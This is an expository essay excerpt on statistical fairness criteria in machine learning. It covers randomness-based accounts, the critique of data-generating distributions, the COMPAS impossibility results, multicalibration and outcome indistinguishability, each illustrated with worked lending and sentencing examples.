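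They also leave approximation for future work, and here the equivalence may break down. Shares in real data are almost never exactly equal, so both an auditor and a statistician need a tolerance. Suppose a bank approves 47 per cent of men and 45 per cent of women. An auditor who uses the 80 per cent rule passes the bank regardless of its size, because 45/47 is about 0.96. A statistician who tests for randomness compares the gap with its standard error. With 100 men and 100 women and i.i.d. data, the standard error is about 7 percentage points, so a gap of 2 points could easily be chance. With half a million of each, the standard error is about 0.1 points, and the statistician will conclude that the decisions are not random relative to gender. Both tests approximate the same exact condition, but they give different results for the larger bank.

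### "Perfectly fair" data

Derr and Williamson take "perfectly fair" data to mean data that are fair to every possible group, which by Proposition 1 means random relative to every possible selection rule. By Kamke's proof, a sequence can meet that condition only in trivial cases, such as an endless repetition of one symbol. Perfectly fair data therefore either do not exist or are useless for statistics. Derr and Williamson call it a fairy tale that there could be such data and that fairness methods are needed only because we lack them, though discussions of fair machine learning sometimes seem to presuppose this.

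The same result holds for a finite record, without any theory of infinite sequences. If 100 of 200 applicants repay, those 100 form a group with a repayment rate of 100 per cent, twice the overall rate. The rate is the same in every possible group only if everyone repays or nobody does. Likewise, the only predictors that are fair to every possible group are those that give everyone the same answer.

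The conclusion is correct for this meaning of "perfectly fair", but few people who want fair data mean something so demanding. They usually care about gender, ethnicity and a few other groups, and by Wald's theorem, there are sequences that are random relative to any such list. In case (a) above, the repayment data are perfectly fair to men and women, since 50 of each repaid. Other people call data fair if past discrimination has not distorted the records. Equal frequencies cannot establish this, because a biased recording process could also produce them.

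Derr and Williamson also use the link in the opposite direction, to argue against any absolute definition of randomness. If Martin-Löf's definition were the only correct one, a random sequence would be fair to every group that a computer program can pick out, and fairness would be as absolute as randomness. But people have argued about discrimination for generations without finding a single definition of fairness. It is also unclear why computable groups should matter morally, and nobody knows whether the women in an endless list of applicants form such a group.

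This argument assumes that fairness must use the same selection rules as randomness. Someone could accept Martin-Löf's definition as the only correct account of randomness and still hold that a bank has to be fair only to men and women. Many sequences meet this much weaker demand without being random in Martin-Löf's sense. The puzzle about computability also does not arise for any actual bank, because a program can contain a finite list of its female applicants.

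### Fair predictors as randomizers

A bank can make its predictions random relative to gender even if the data are not. Derr and Williamson conclude that methods for fair machine learning can potentially be interpreted as adding randomness to predictions after the fact, which would make fair predictors "randomizers".

Many of these methods use no coin or lottery, although the word "randomizer" suggests one. A bank can satisfy Independence by ranking men and women separately by score and approving the top 50 of each. Running the program again on the same applicants gives the same decisions, and a loan officer who knows the scores and cut-offs can predict all of them. Approving everyone also satisfies Independence and is even easier to predict. Neither predictor is random in the everyday sense, but both are randomizers in von Mises's relative sense, because knowing an applicant's gender doesn't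 help in guessing the decision.

Other methods do use chance. Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, adjust an existing predictor to satisfy Separation. Where necessary, they change some predictions at random, with probabilities that depend on the person's group and original prediction.

Suppose the bank's predictor treats men as in the original test: 45 of the 60 who repay get a yes, and so do 10 of the 40 who default. But this time it is better at judging women, and gives a yes to 36 of the 40 who repay and only 6 of the 60 who default. Separation fails, because the rates are 75 and 25 per cent for men and 90 and 10 per cent for women. The bank can repair this by reversing each woman's prediction with probability 3/16. The expected numbers of women with a yes are then

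- among those who repay: 36 × 13/16 + 4 × 3/16 = 30 of 40, or 75 per cent;
- among those who default: 6 × 13/16 + 54 × 3/16 = 15 of 60, or 25 per cent.

These are the same rates as for men, and the same counts as in the original test. But the coin flips make the predictor less accurate, reducing the number of women it classifies correctly from 90 out of 100 to an average of 75. The bank now refuses loans to some women who would have repaid, so that its error rates are the same for both sexes.

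A coin flip also gives people with low scores some chance, which a cut-off does not. *Scarce Resource Allocations That Rely On Machine Learning Should Be Randomized* defends weighted lotteries partly for this reason, because the scores are uncertain. A bank may have framed the problem badly, chosen the wrong variables or collected skewed data, and so have underestimated some people's claims. Applying a fixed rule treats these estimates as more certain than they are. Separate cut-offs for men and women make the predictions random relative to gender, but they still give no chance to a woman who ranks 51st.

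How a bank removes chance from a randomized predictor can also affect fairness. Instead of flipping a coin for each applicant, the bank might fix every decision in advance with a function of the applicant's details, chosen so that about the right share are approved. *Metric-Fair Classifier Derandomization* (2022) proves that one such method can violate metric fairness, a version of individual fairness. Two nearly identical applicants who had nearly the same chance of a loan may then get opposite answers every time they apply. Each group's approval rate can stay about the same, so a test of randomness relative to gender would not detect the change.

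Derr and Williamson also use the idea of randomizers to explain why fairness tends to reduce accuracy. An accurate predictor uses every dependence between what the bank knows and what it wants to predict, including any dependence on gender, which a fair predictor is designed to ignore.

The explanation works well for Independence when base rates differ. In case (c), 40 women and 60 men repay, so the perfect predictor fails Independence. To equalise approvals, the bank has to change at least 20 decisions, for example by approving 10 women who will default and refusing 10 men who would have repaid. Its accuracy then falls from 100 to 90 per cent. In general, if the two groups are equally large and their base rates differ by d, any predictor that satisfies Independence gets at least a share d/2 of its predictions wrong.

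Imposing a fairness criterion does not always reduce accuracy, and Derr and Williamson say only that it usually does. In case (a), the predictor approves all the women, half of whom default, and refuses at least 20 men who would have repaid, so it is right about at most 130 of the 200 applicants. A better predictor could approve exactly those who repay, which would satisfy Independence and raise accuracy. The dependence on gender that the bank gives up had no predictive value. A perfect predictor satisfies Separation whatever the base rates are. Separation reduces accuracy when, as in the coin-flipping example, a predictor is better for one group than another and the bank cannot improve the worse predictions. All these counts are based on the recorded labels, so if the labels are biased, the measure of accuracy is too.

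### Later work on calibration

The article on fairness ends with the conjecture that calibration is another way to connect randomness to fairness, and the journal version mentions work by Cynthia Dwork and colleagues that connects fairness with pseudorandomness. In *Four Facets of Forecast Felicity*, Derr and Williamson (2024) develop the relation between calibration and randomness, though not specifically for fairness. This later theory is about forecasts and outcomes together, so it avoids the gap between labels and predictions.

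They describe a game with three players. A forecaster announces a probability P that an applicant will repay. A gambler then chooses any bet that would not make money on average if P were correct. Finally, nature reveals the outcome y, which is 1 for repayment and 0 for default. If the gambler gets rich, the forecasts fit the outcomes poorly.

In this game the gambler's best bets pay a multiple of y − P. The total winnings from a group therefore grow with the difference between the share who repay and the average forecast, so they measure how badly the forecasts fit that group. Derr and Williamson say that forecasts are calibrated on a group if this difference is within some tolerance.

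Suppose 40 of 100 women and 60 of 100 men repay their loans, and the bank forecasts a 0.5 probability of repayment for everyone. The forecast is right on average, but a gambler who knows each applicant's gender can profit by betting that men will repay. The gambler wins €0.50 for each man who repays and loses €0.50 for each who defaults, for a profit of €30 − €20 = €10. Betting against repayment by women yields another €10. If the bank instead forecasts 0.4 for women and 0.6 for men, both bets yield nothing.

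We can describe the gambler's €20 by saying that the bank's forecasts are bad because they don't fit the outcomes for men and women, or that the outcomes are not random relative to the forecasts because gender reveals a pattern the forecasts miss. Derr and Williamson argue that these descriptions are mathematically the same condition. The equivalence is exact for von Mises's definition of randomness, but for definitions that allow every computable gambler, they claim one direction of it only with reservations.

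If every woman gets a forecast of 0.4 and every man gets 0.6, repayment counts as random relative to gender even though the base rates differ. By the standard of the fairness article, the same repayments are not random, because that standard measures outcomes against one overall frequency instead of a forecast for each person. Using individual forecasts also means that randomness corresponds to calibration rather than Independence. These forecasts are calibrated for women and for men, but they fail Independence as badly as possible, since every man scores higher than every woman. A bank that asks for calibration still has to say which definition it means. *Three Types of Calibration with Properties and their Semantic and Formal Relationships* (2025) sorts the many existing definitions into three types.

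The later article also helps to show that equivalent conditions need not have the same status. Derr and Williamson write of the two descriptions, "Syntactically, there is no difference, semantically there is." By the same reasoning, fairness and randomness can be expressed by the same equation even if only one of them is an assumption. The bank that loses €20 can revise its forecasts but not who repaid. If the gambler wins nothing, the bank has learned only that the bets this gambler tried did not win against its forecasts. Someone who also knew the applicants' ages might still have made money.

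## The view that there is no true distribution to be fair to

Von Mises's limits are defined for infinite sequences, and the i.i.d. assumption refers to a distribution that nobody has observed. A bank deals only with a finite number of people, those who have applied and those who will. In *The Costs of Pretending That There Are Data-Generating Probability Distributions*, Höltgen and Williamson (2024) argue that researchers should not assume a data-generating distribution for data about people, even as an idealisation. (They published the paper in 2026 at FAccT, a computing conference on fairness and accountability. Williamson is also Derr's co-author.) If they are right, there is no true distribution of applicants for a predictor to be fair or unfair to.

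They accept such distributions as a useful idealisation for dice, roulette wheels and random-number generators, which are stable enough, and they think many languages may be stable enough too.

### Three borrowers with the same profile

One could define the true distribution as the frequencies in a whole population. The true probability that Americans with a given profile commit a crime within a year would then be the share who do, counted over ten or twenty years, and a data set would be a sample from that record. Höltgen and Williamson object that someone has to choose the years. When a file contains many details about each person, few people have the same profile, so the share over ten years can be far from the share over twenty, and nothing makes either figure the true one.

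They also doubt that anyone should want such figures. Suppose that among millions of borrowers, only three combine a certain very high income with certain other favourable details, and two of them happen to default. The true probability of default for this profile would be 2/3, and a fourth such borrower would change it to 1/2 or 3/4. A bank that refused that borrower on these grounds would ignore the much better supported pattern that people with high incomes default less often.

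Even a bank that knew the population's frequencies could go wrong about the future. I.i.d. draws from a finite population are draws with replacement, so the same case can turn up again. In reality, the cases a bank has seen are not the ones it still has to predict. If the two defaults are already in its files and the third borrower applies next year, the frequency in the population is 2/3, but the frequency among future borrowers is 0. (Höltgen and Williamson make the same complaint about guarantees for multicalibration, which requires scores to match frequencies within many groups.)

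These examples count against identifying the distribution with a population. Someone could instead think of it as a tendency behind the data, and say that the true default probability for the rich profile is 2 per cent and the bank had bad luck. Data on three borrowers is too little to test that claim. The usual reason for believing in such tendencies is that predictors trained on some people do well on others. Höltgen and Williamson reply that we can explain this success without assuming such tendencies exist.

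### Counting the draws that mislead

They replace the true distribution with an urn. Each relevant person, past or future, is a ball marked with their details and label. The past cases are the balls that have been taken out and not put back. Suppose the urn holds 2,000 applicants, 1,000 of whom repay, and we take out 1,000. In more than 99 per cent of the possible selections, between 47 and 53 per cent of the applicants taken out repay, and so do between 47 and 53 per cent of those left behind. This follows from counting the selections, without assigning a probability to any of them.

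Learning is harder than estimating one share, because a learning method searches for a predictor that does well on the handful. With enough predictors to choose from, one of them will do well by luck. Höltgen and Williamson handle this by adapting a theorem from a 1982 book by Vladimir Vapnik, one of the founders of learning theory. Take l + k people, draw l of them as the training set, and consider a family of predictors with VC dimension h. If k ≥ l > 2/ε, then

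μ[ sup |u′(α) − v(α)| > ε ] < 9 × (2l)ʰ/h! × exp(−ε²l/4).

Here v(α) is the share of the training cases that predictor α gets wrong, and u′(α) is the share it gets wrong among the k people left in the urn. "Sup" is the largest gap between the two shares for any predictor in the family, and μ is the proportion of possible training draws in which that gap exceeds ε. The VC dimension measures how flexible the family is. It is the size of the largest set of people for whom the family can produce every pattern of yes and no predictions.

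The formula limits the proportion of training draws in which at least one predictor the bank might choose has an error rate among the remaining people that differs from its training error rate by more than ε. Suppose the bank considers only predictors that approve everyone above some income. Some cut-offs approve a given person and others refuse them, but no cut-off refuses the richer of two people and approves the poorer, so h = 1. With 30,000 training cases, at least as many remaining people, and ε = 0.05, the right-hand side is about 0.004. So in at least 99.6 per cent of draws, every possible cut-off has an error rate among the remaining people within 5 percentage points of its error rate in training. With 200 training cases, the right-hand side is above 3,000, which is uninformative because a proportion can never exceed 1.

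The same bound covers approval rates, because if we label everyone "no", a predictor's error rate is its approval rate. To compare men with women, the bank would apply the bound to each group separately, so the guarantee is weaker for a small group.

If the number of people still to come grows without limit, drawing without replacement becomes the same as drawing with replacement, and the result becomes Vapnik's. Learning theory already used the urn in transductive learning, where researchers try to predict the labels of a fixed set of cases and draw the training cases without replacement from a finite population. *Localized Complexities for Transductive Learning* (2014) traces error bounds for this setting back to Vapnik's book, and *Even Sharper Bounds for Transductive Learning and Its Applications* (2026) tightens them further. Höltgen and Williamson go beyond this work by treating the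 urn as the normal setting for data about people and reading μ as a count of draws instead of a probability.

### Which people to count

Someone still has to choose the population that the data represent. Höltgen and Williamson tested how much this choice matters using US census data. In each of the four largest states, they trained pairs of models, one on records from 2017 and the other on records from 2014 to 2017, including all the 2017 records used for the first. Both models then predicted, for 2018, whether a person earned more than $50,000. With tuned gradient-boosted trees, a method that combines many small decision trees, about 10% of people got predictions that differed by at least 10%. Accuracy was almost the same for both sets of training years. The predictions differed less with coarser trees and more with finer trees of similar accuracy.

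Someone who believes in a true distribution can explain part of this disagreement. The models trained on four years had more records as well as older ones, and two imperfect estimates of the same quantity will differ. Separating the effect of having more records from the effect of having older ones would require comparing models trained on equal numbers of records. But the result shows that a bank has no reason based on accuracy to prefer one choice of years, although the choice changes what the model predicts for many individuals.

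The choice of details matters in the same way. In the bank's original test, half of all applicants repaid, as did 40 per cent of women, 75 per cent of applicants who received a yes, and 67 per cent of women who received a yes. A woman who received a yes belongs to all four classes, so it is unclear which figure is her probability of repaying. Philosophers call this the reference class problem. Adding more details does not solve it, because eventually the class contains only her, and its repayment rate is 0 or 1.

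The problem affects any fairness criterion that refers to a person's own risk. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) discusses actuarial fairness, which requires each customer's insurance premium to equal that customer's expected claims. Insurers will compute different risks for the same 40-year-old man depending on whether they ask only for his age or only for his sex, so nobody can test whether his premium matches his individual risk.

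In *A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions*, Höltgen (2026) denies that this is a problem. He holds that every probability is the output of a prediction method, and that we should choose a method whose predictions add up to the right number of events over the sets we care about. Doctors told Angelina Jolie that she had an 87 per cent risk of breast cancer, presumably from statistics on women with the same genetic mutation. Höltgen thinks she was right to regard this as her own risk, as long as she understood that it depended on a model. This seems a good answer for someone who makes many similar decisions, such as a bank. It helps less when an applicant wants to know why the bank compared her with those people rather than others, and Höltgen and Williamson agree that the choice is harder to justify from the applicant's perspective.

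### Fairness as a count

Without a true distribution, the three fairness criteria can still be defined by counting outcomes in a specified set of people. Independence might mean that this bank approved equal shares of the men and women who applied in 2026. Anyone with the records can check this once the year ends, and the figures have no sampling error. The standard error on the women's 45 per cent in the original test matters only for conclusions about women outside that test.

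*Leveraging Machine Learning for Official Statistics* (2024) makes the same distinction between the number of defective bolts in one box and the number a machine produces on average. Höltgen and Williamson would say that for people there are only counts in particular groups, including future groups, and no underlying average. On this view, a bank that promises to be fair next year is predicting a count, not describing a permanent feature of its predictor.

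Theorists derive trade-offs between fairness and accuracy from an ideal predictor, which uses the true probability of a positive label for every profile and predicts a positive label when that probability is above one half. No other predictor that uses the same details is more accurate, so a fairness requirement cannot improve accuracy and may lower it. Höltgen and Williamson reply that trained models are not close to any such ideal, so the argument does not establish that making them fairer must reduce their accuracy.

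Their main evidence comes from *Reconsidering Fairness Through Unawareness From the Perspective of Model Multiplicity* (Höltgen and Oliver, 2025), which compares models trained with and without the protected attribute, the entry that records a person's sensitive group. The models were trained on two sets of US census data and one of Swiss job seekers. The protected attributes were either sex and race or gender and citizenship, depending on the dataset. Omitting the protected attribute cut disparate impact, the gap between the groups' rates of positive predictions, by 15 to 80 per cent. Accuracy sometimes rose, and never fell by as much as 1 per cent.

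Part of the explanation is that logistic regression, a common method, adds up a person's weighted details and converts the total into a probability along an S-shaped curve. If sex is one of the details, every man's total rises by the same amount. An amount that moves a probability from 0.90 to 0.95 also moves one from 0.50 to about 0.68, because the curve is steepest in the middle, where the cut-off lies. In a small example from New York, Höltgen and Oliver predicted income from education and sex, and 47.7 per cent of men and 21.2 per cent of women received a yes. With education alone, the gap shrank and changed direction, to 38.9 per cent of men and 44.9 per cent of women, while accuracy went from 70.0 to 69.9 per cent.

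Other studies support the same conclusion. In *Bayesian Learning to Select Fair Classifiers* (2026), boosted trees predicting Californian incomes were 82.2 per cent accurate both with and, apparently, without access to ethnicity, but the largest gap between ethnic groups was 40.5 percentage points in one case and 35.3 in the other. *Statistical Guarantees in the Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (2025) found that disparate impact varies substantially when researchers merely retrain the same kind of model.

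Omitting the group attribute can still do harm. *Protecting the Protected Group* (2019) constructs a case in which the meaning of an applicant's other details depends on the group. A lender that ignores the group then can't tell good borrowers from bad, so it stops lending, which leaves both groups and the lender worse off. Höltgen and Oliver recommend testing models with and without the attribute, and do not claim that omitting it is enough for fairness.

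Some trade-offs do not depend on an ideal predictor either. If two groups are of equal size, counting people shows that a predictor satisfying Independence must have an error rate of at least half the difference in their base rates. In the census data on income, the base rates for men and women differ by about 15 percentage points, so the minimum is about 7 per cent. Höltgen and Oliver's boosted trees had an error rate of about 18 per cent. The minimum therefore does not rule out a predictor that is fairer and just as accurate, although it does not guarantee that anyone can find one.

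### Idealisation and the actual split

Höltgen and Williamson argue that assuming a data-generating distribution, even if it is a useful idealisation like others in science, makes a modelling choice look like a discovery. When critics attacked an Austrian model for allocating job training, its defenders replied that the predictions followed "the real chances on the labour market" as far as possible. The model included gender and put 5 per cent of women, but only 3 per cent of men, into the group with chances judged too poor for training. Höltgen and Oliver imitated the system with Swiss data. For boosted trees, removing gender reduced the gender gap in that group from 4.4 to 1.6 percentage points, while a standard measure of how well the scores rank people fell only from 0.700 to 0.697. The supposedly real chances therefore depended heavily on the designers' choice to include gender.

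That is a strong argument against calling predictions "real chances", but a weaker one against the mathematics, because an analyst can still use a distribution after stating which population and years it covers. *Fixed-Size Active Statistical Inference* (2026) does something like this by first drawing a finite population i.i.d. from a "super-population" and then sampling from the finite population.

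*Machine Learning Beyond Statistical Consistency for Hybrid AI* (2026) supports Höltgen and Williamson with a different argument. If the aim is to learn true probabilities, counting a predictor's errors is circular because it requires already knowing those probabilities. The objection does not apply to a bank that counts wrong predictions of repayment, because the bank can check those predictions against the labels.

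A more serious difficulty is that the theorem is about the proportion of possible draws from the urn that mislead, but the bank has only one draw, determined by when people borrowed. Suppose 1,000 people borrow, 500 before a recession and 500 after, and 90 per cent of the first group repay but only 60 per cent of the second. Almost every way of dividing these people into two halves gives similar repayment rates, but the only division that matters to the bank is between past and future borrowers, whose rates differ by 30 percentage points.

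Philosophers have had this argument about induction in general. Donald Williams in 1947 and David Stove in 1986 argued that since most large samples match their populations, it is reasonable to believe that ours does. *An Argument By Stove Against Inductive Scepticism* quotes Marcus Giaquinto's reply that if many ravens are not black, but those ravens live in remote places and are hard to spot, our sample will probably mislead us even though most possible samples would not. Defenders answer, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Problem of Induction*, that the inference is reasonable unless we have grounds to suspect the sample. Banks have such grounds, since they know that economies and applicants change.

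Höltgen and Williamson acknowledge that treating every draw as equally probable is a further assumption, and Höltgen writes that a similar counting result applies only if there is reason to think the sample is unbiased. The urn model therefore replaces the assumption of a fixed distribution with the assumption that the actual split is typical. This is still a modelling assumption, but it concerns people the bank can name, and the bank can test it by splitting old records at an earlier date. In a test of this kind, Höltgen and Williamson's census models trained on 2014 data became less accurate with each later year.

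## The view that fairness is a property of a predictor and a distribution together

The standard view in computer science is that a fairness criterion is a function that takes a predictor and a distribution of people and returns a pass or a fail. The distribution can be idealised, or it can be the proportions in a specified set of people, as Höltgen and Williamson prefer. A bank that doesn't assume a true distribution can therefore still apply the three criteria, because they require only a predictor and a set of applicants.

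Accuracy also depends on both the predictor and the distribution. Barocas and colleagues define it as P(Ŷ = Y), the probability that the prediction matches the label. In the bank's original test, the predictor was correct for 150 of the 200 applicants, an accuracy of 75 per cent, but it might be less accurate at another branch. This dependence doesn't make accuracy an assumption, and engineers can still influence it.

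Whether a predictor counts as fair can also depend on the population. In the original test, the predictor satisfied Separation but failed the other two criteria because 60 men but only 40 women repaid. Suppose that 40 of 100 men repay at a second branch, and that the predictor again approves three quarters of those who repay and a quarter of those who default. The men's counts then match the women's, so the same predictor satisfies all three criteria.

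With some exceptions, we have to know the population before we can call a predictor fair. A predictor satisfies Independence in every population only if it gives everybody the same chance of a yes. Otherwise some man's profile and some woman's profile get different chances, and Independence fails in a population where every man has the first profile and every woman the second. The same argument works for Separation. Sufficiency, however, holds in every population for a bank that approves every man and refuses every woman, because no man and woman ever receive the same prediction to compare.

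Barocas and colleagues describe three points at which a designer can still intervene. Before training, the designer can transform the applicants' details so that they carry no information about gender, and a predictor trained on the result will satisfy Independence. During training, the designer can impose the criterion as a constraint, which can give the best results but requires access to the data and the training code. After training, the designer can adjust the outputs, for instance with separate cut-offs, even if nobody can look inside the predictor.

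Sufficiency often needs no intervention, so a bank that reports it may have done nothing special to achieve it. Barocas and colleagues trained a standard model on census records from California, Texas and Florida to predict income, and its scores were nearly calibrated for White, Black and Asian people and for both sexes. Ordinary training fits the score to the frequency of the label among people with the same details, and a score that matches this frequency is calibrated for any group the details identify.

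In their case study of US credit scores, they compared several ways of setting cut-offs on the same score for 174,047 people, assuming that a default costs the lender six times what a repaid loan earns. The most profitable cut-offs gave loans to creditworthy Asian people at twice the rate of creditworthy Black people. Separation removes this gap by definition. Independence equalised approval rates, but Black people who went on to default got loans at more than three times the rate of Asian people who did. The people and their scores were the same each time, so the differences came from the choice of cut-offs, and whoever makes that choice is answerable for them.

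The standard view contains an assumption about data. It represents a population as a fixed distribution, which implies that predictions cannot change anyone's label. Barocas and colleagues point out that this is often false. For example, a school that predicts a student will drop out may step in and prevent it. Derr and Williamson are therefore right that there is a modelling assumption, but it is made when someone specifies the distribution, and the fairness criterion remains a requirement on the predictor.

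### How base rates constrain a predictor

A dispute about criminal justice showed that designers cannot choose every rate freely. COMPAS, a program from the company Northpointe, scores US defendants from 1 to 10 for their risk of reoffending. In 2016, the news organisation ProPublica analysed scores from Broward County, Florida, and concluded that COMPAS was biased against black defendants. COMPAS had rated black defendants high risk nearly twice as often as white defendants among people who did not reoffend within two years, and low risk about half as often among those who did.

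Northpointe replied that black and white defendants with a high-risk rating went on to reoffend at about the same rate. Other critics of ProPublica showed that the scores were calibrated for both groups. ProPublica was complaining about a failure of Separation, and its critics were defending COMPAS with versions of Sufficiency. (The positive label here is reoffending, so a positive prediction harms the person, whereas in lending it helps.)

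Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, showed that the two findings are connected. Take a group of N people and define four rates:

- p, the base rate, is the share of the group who reoffend.
- FNR, the false negative rate, is the share of reoffenders with a low-risk rating.
- FPR, the false positive rate, is the share of non-reoffenders with a high-risk rating.
- PPV, the positive predictive value, is the share of people with a high-risk rating who reoffend.

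The group has pN reoffenders, and pN(1 − FNR) of them have a high-risk rating. These people make up a share PPV of all high-risk ratings, so for each of them there are (1 − PPV)/PPV people with a high-risk rating who do not reoffend. Multiplying the two gives the number of false positives, and dividing by the (1 − p)N non-reoffenders gives the false positive rate:

FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR).

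If two groups have the same PPV and the same FNR but different base rates, their false positive rates have to differ. Here are two groups of 1,000 people, both with a PPV of 0.6 and an FNR of 0.4:

| Base rate | Reoffenders | Reoffenders rated high risk | Everyone rated high risk | False positives | FPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 500 | 300 | 500 | 200 of 500 | 40% |
| 0.3 | 300 | 180 | 300 | 120 of 700 | 17% |

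Chouldechova also calculates the effect of such a gap under a simple sentencing rule that gives everyone rated high risk the maximum sentence and everyone else the minimum. If the two sentences are two years apart, non-reoffenders in the first group serve about five and a half months longer on average than those in the second.

In the COMPAS data, 51 per cent of black defendants and 39 per cent of white defendants reoffended. If both groups had the same PPV and false negative rate, the formula would give black defendants a false positive rate about 1.6 times that of white defendants. The actual gap was wider because the false negative rates also differed.

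Given the base rates, the formula limits which combinations of PPV and error rates are possible, and the designer chooses among them. For example, a designer could keep the PPV at 0.6 in both groups of the table and lower the first group's false positive rate to 17 per cent, but the program would then miss about 74 per cent of that group's reoffenders instead of 40 per cent.

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a similar result for scores, again with COMPAS as an example. They consider three conditions: the scores are calibrated within each group, people with a positive label have the same average score in both groups, and so do people with a negative label. All three can hold only if the groups have equal base rates or the score predicts perfectly.

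A short calculation shows why. Let a be the average score of people with a positive label and b the average score of people with a negative label. In a group with base rate p, the average score is pa + (1 − p)b. Calibration makes this equal to the base rate, so pa + (1 − p)b = p, which we can rearrange to

b = p(1 − a + b).

The equation has to hold for both groups with the same a and b. If p differs between the groups, this requires 1 − a + b = 0, so a = 1 + b. Since scores lie between 0 and 1, a must be 1 and b must be 0, which means the score is never wrong.

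Kleinberg and colleagues also prove that a score that comes close to meeting all three conditions must come close to one of the two exceptions. Better engineering can get around this only by making predictions nearly perfect. The result also applies to a judge who assigns scores by hand.

### Multicalibration

One response to these results is to stop asking for equal error rates. In *Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses*, Hébert-Johnson, Kim and colleagues (2017) imagine a forecaster predicting rain a year ahead for ten winter days in two cities. The forecaster gives one city an 80 per cent chance of rain every day and the other 20 per cent, and it then rains on eight days and two days respectively. The mayor of the wetter city could complain that her city's sunny days were given a much higher chance of rain than the other city's sunny days. But nobody could have known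 a year ahead which days would be sunny, so it is hard to see what the forecaster did wrong.

Hébert-Johnson and colleagues therefore keep calibration but strengthen it. Calibration by group is weak because a bank can satisfy it by giving every woman a score equal to the average repayment rate for women. If 40 per cent of women repay and every woman scores 0.4, women with excellent credit records get no benefit from them. Multicalibration requires calibration at every score level within every group in a chosen collection. The groups can overlap, and one might be women who have held the same job for five years.

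Their algorithm for achieving this is simple in outline:

1. Give everyone a score of 0.5.
2. Look for a group and a score level at which the score differs from the frequency of positive labels by more than a set tolerance.
3. Shift the scores of those people by the difference.
4. Repeat until no such group and level remain.

Suppose that 100 people have a score of 0.5 and 50 of them have a positive label, so the score is right overall. But 60 of them belong to a group in the collection, and 36 of those 60 (60 per cent) have a positive label, compared with 14 of the other 40 (35 per cent). The algorithm raises the scores of the 60 to 0.6. If the people outside the group also form a group in the collection, it lowers the scores of the other 40 to 0.35.

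A correction for one group can spoil the scores of an overlapping group, but the process still ends because every correction reduces the total squared error, the sum of (label − score)² over all people. Before the shift, the 60 people contribute 60 × 0.5² = 15. Afterwards they contribute 36 × 0.4² + 24 × 0.6² = 14.4. The reduction of 0.6 is the number of people times the square of the shift, 60 × 0.1². The shift for the other 40 people removes another 40 × 0.15² = 0.9.

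The total can't fall below zero, so the algorithm eventually stops. With 10,000 people, the total starts at 2,500. If each correction moves at least 500 people by at least 0.05, it reduces the total by at least 1.25, so the algorithm makes at most 2,000 corrections, however many groups the collection contains. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues prove their own limit in the same way, but they assume each person has a true probability and measure the distance from it, while the calculation above uses only the labels.

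Multicalibration is compatible with accuracy, since the corrections reduce squared error. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues prove that for any set of predictors there is a multicalibrated one that is almost as accurate as the best of them. However, multicalibration does not help satisfy Independence or Separation. Before the corrections, all 100 people had the same score. Afterwards, a bank with a cut-off of 0.5 approves the 60 and refuses the 40, including 14 who would have repaid. The method also takes the labels as given, so it offers no protection if past discrimination has distorted them.

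For a file of past applicants, all this is arithmetic, but a guarantee about new applicants requires an assumption about how they resemble the old ones. The algorithm also picks the score levels to check after it has used the data, so it may correct for chance patterns. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues guard against this with differential privacy, a technique that limits how much any one person's record can influence the result. For the same reason, Derr and Williamson required people to choose selection rules before seeing the data.

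### Which groups to include

How much multicalibration protects people depends on which groups it covers. The bank that approved only younger women and older men satisfied Independence for each sex and each age group while refusing every older woman. The computer scientist Michael Kearns and colleagues call this fairness gerrymandering, after the practice of drawing electoral districts to favour one party. Their remedy, as Hébert-Johnson and colleagues describe it, is to require Independence or Separation for a much richer collection of groups.

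Rich collections of groups are hard to check. If a bank records ten yes-or-no details about each applicant, and a group's definition can require a yes, require a no or ignore each detail, there are 3¹⁰ = 59,049 possible groups. The narrowest 1,024 specify all ten details, and the 200 applicants in the bank's test would leave at least 824 of them empty. Both teams also show that searching for a group with a violation is closely related to agnostic learning, the problem of finding a good rule of a given type when no such rule fits the data perfectly. Computer scientists believe agnostic learning is very hard in general.

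Requiring a fairness criterion to hold for more groups is not always better, and the effect depends on the criterion. If independence must hold for every possible group, the only predictors left are useless ones that give everyone the same answer, as we saw with "perfectly fair" data. Nobody can build a score that is calibrated for every possible group, because the people who will repay are one such group, so the score would have to equal each person's label.

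Hébert-Johnson and colleagues have another objection to requiring equal rates in every subgroup. Suppose that the strongest students from one population apply to study engineering, while the strongest from another apply to study business. A university that enforces equal rates within each subject will be unfair to qualified applicants from both populations, even if its original predictions were balanced overall. Anyone who lists groups therefore needs to know which criterion the list is for.

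### Outcome indistinguishability

Dwork, Kim and colleagues (2020), in *Outcome Indistinguishability*, replace the collection of groups with a collection of tests. Pick a person at random, and either take the person's real label or invent one by tossing a coin that lands positive with a probability equal to the person's score. A test is a program that receives the person and the label and answers 1 or 0. The predictor is outcome indistinguishable if, for every test A in the collection,

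|P(A answers 1 on a real label) − P(A answers 1 on an invented label)| ≤ ε,

where ε is a small tolerance. In other words, none of the tests can tell the world from the predictor's imitation of it.

Suppose a test is applied to the same 100 people with a score of 0.5, and it outputs 1 when someone belongs to the group of 60 and has a positive label. With real labels, it outputs 1 for 36 of the 100 people. With invented labels, it outputs 1 for an average of 60 × 0.5 = 30, a gap of 6 percentage points. After the algorithm raises the group's scores to 0.6, the average with invented labels is also 36 and the gap disappears.

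Dwork and colleagues define four levels, which differ in what a test may see:

- With no access, it sees only the person and the label. This corresponds to requiring that the average score be right in every group.
- With sample access, it also sees the person's score. This corresponds to multicalibration.
- With oracle access, it can also ask the predictor to score other people.
- With code access, it can read the predictor's program.

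An example shows how the first two levels differ. Suppose that every member of a group has a 50 per cent chance of repaying, but the predictor arbitrarily gives half of them a score of 1 and the rest a score of 0. The average score is right. But a test with access to the scores can output 1 whenever a person with a score of 1 defaults, which happens for about a quarter of the group with real labels and never with invented ones.

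The upper two levels are even more demanding. Dwork and colleagues prove, under plausible assumptions about what computers can do, that meeting them can require a predictor far larger than the tests it must pass. Some predictors therefore pass every test that uses only past predictions but fail a test that involves querying the program. Dwork and colleagues conclude that if courts use risk scores, auditors should at least be able to query the program, which is called oracle access.

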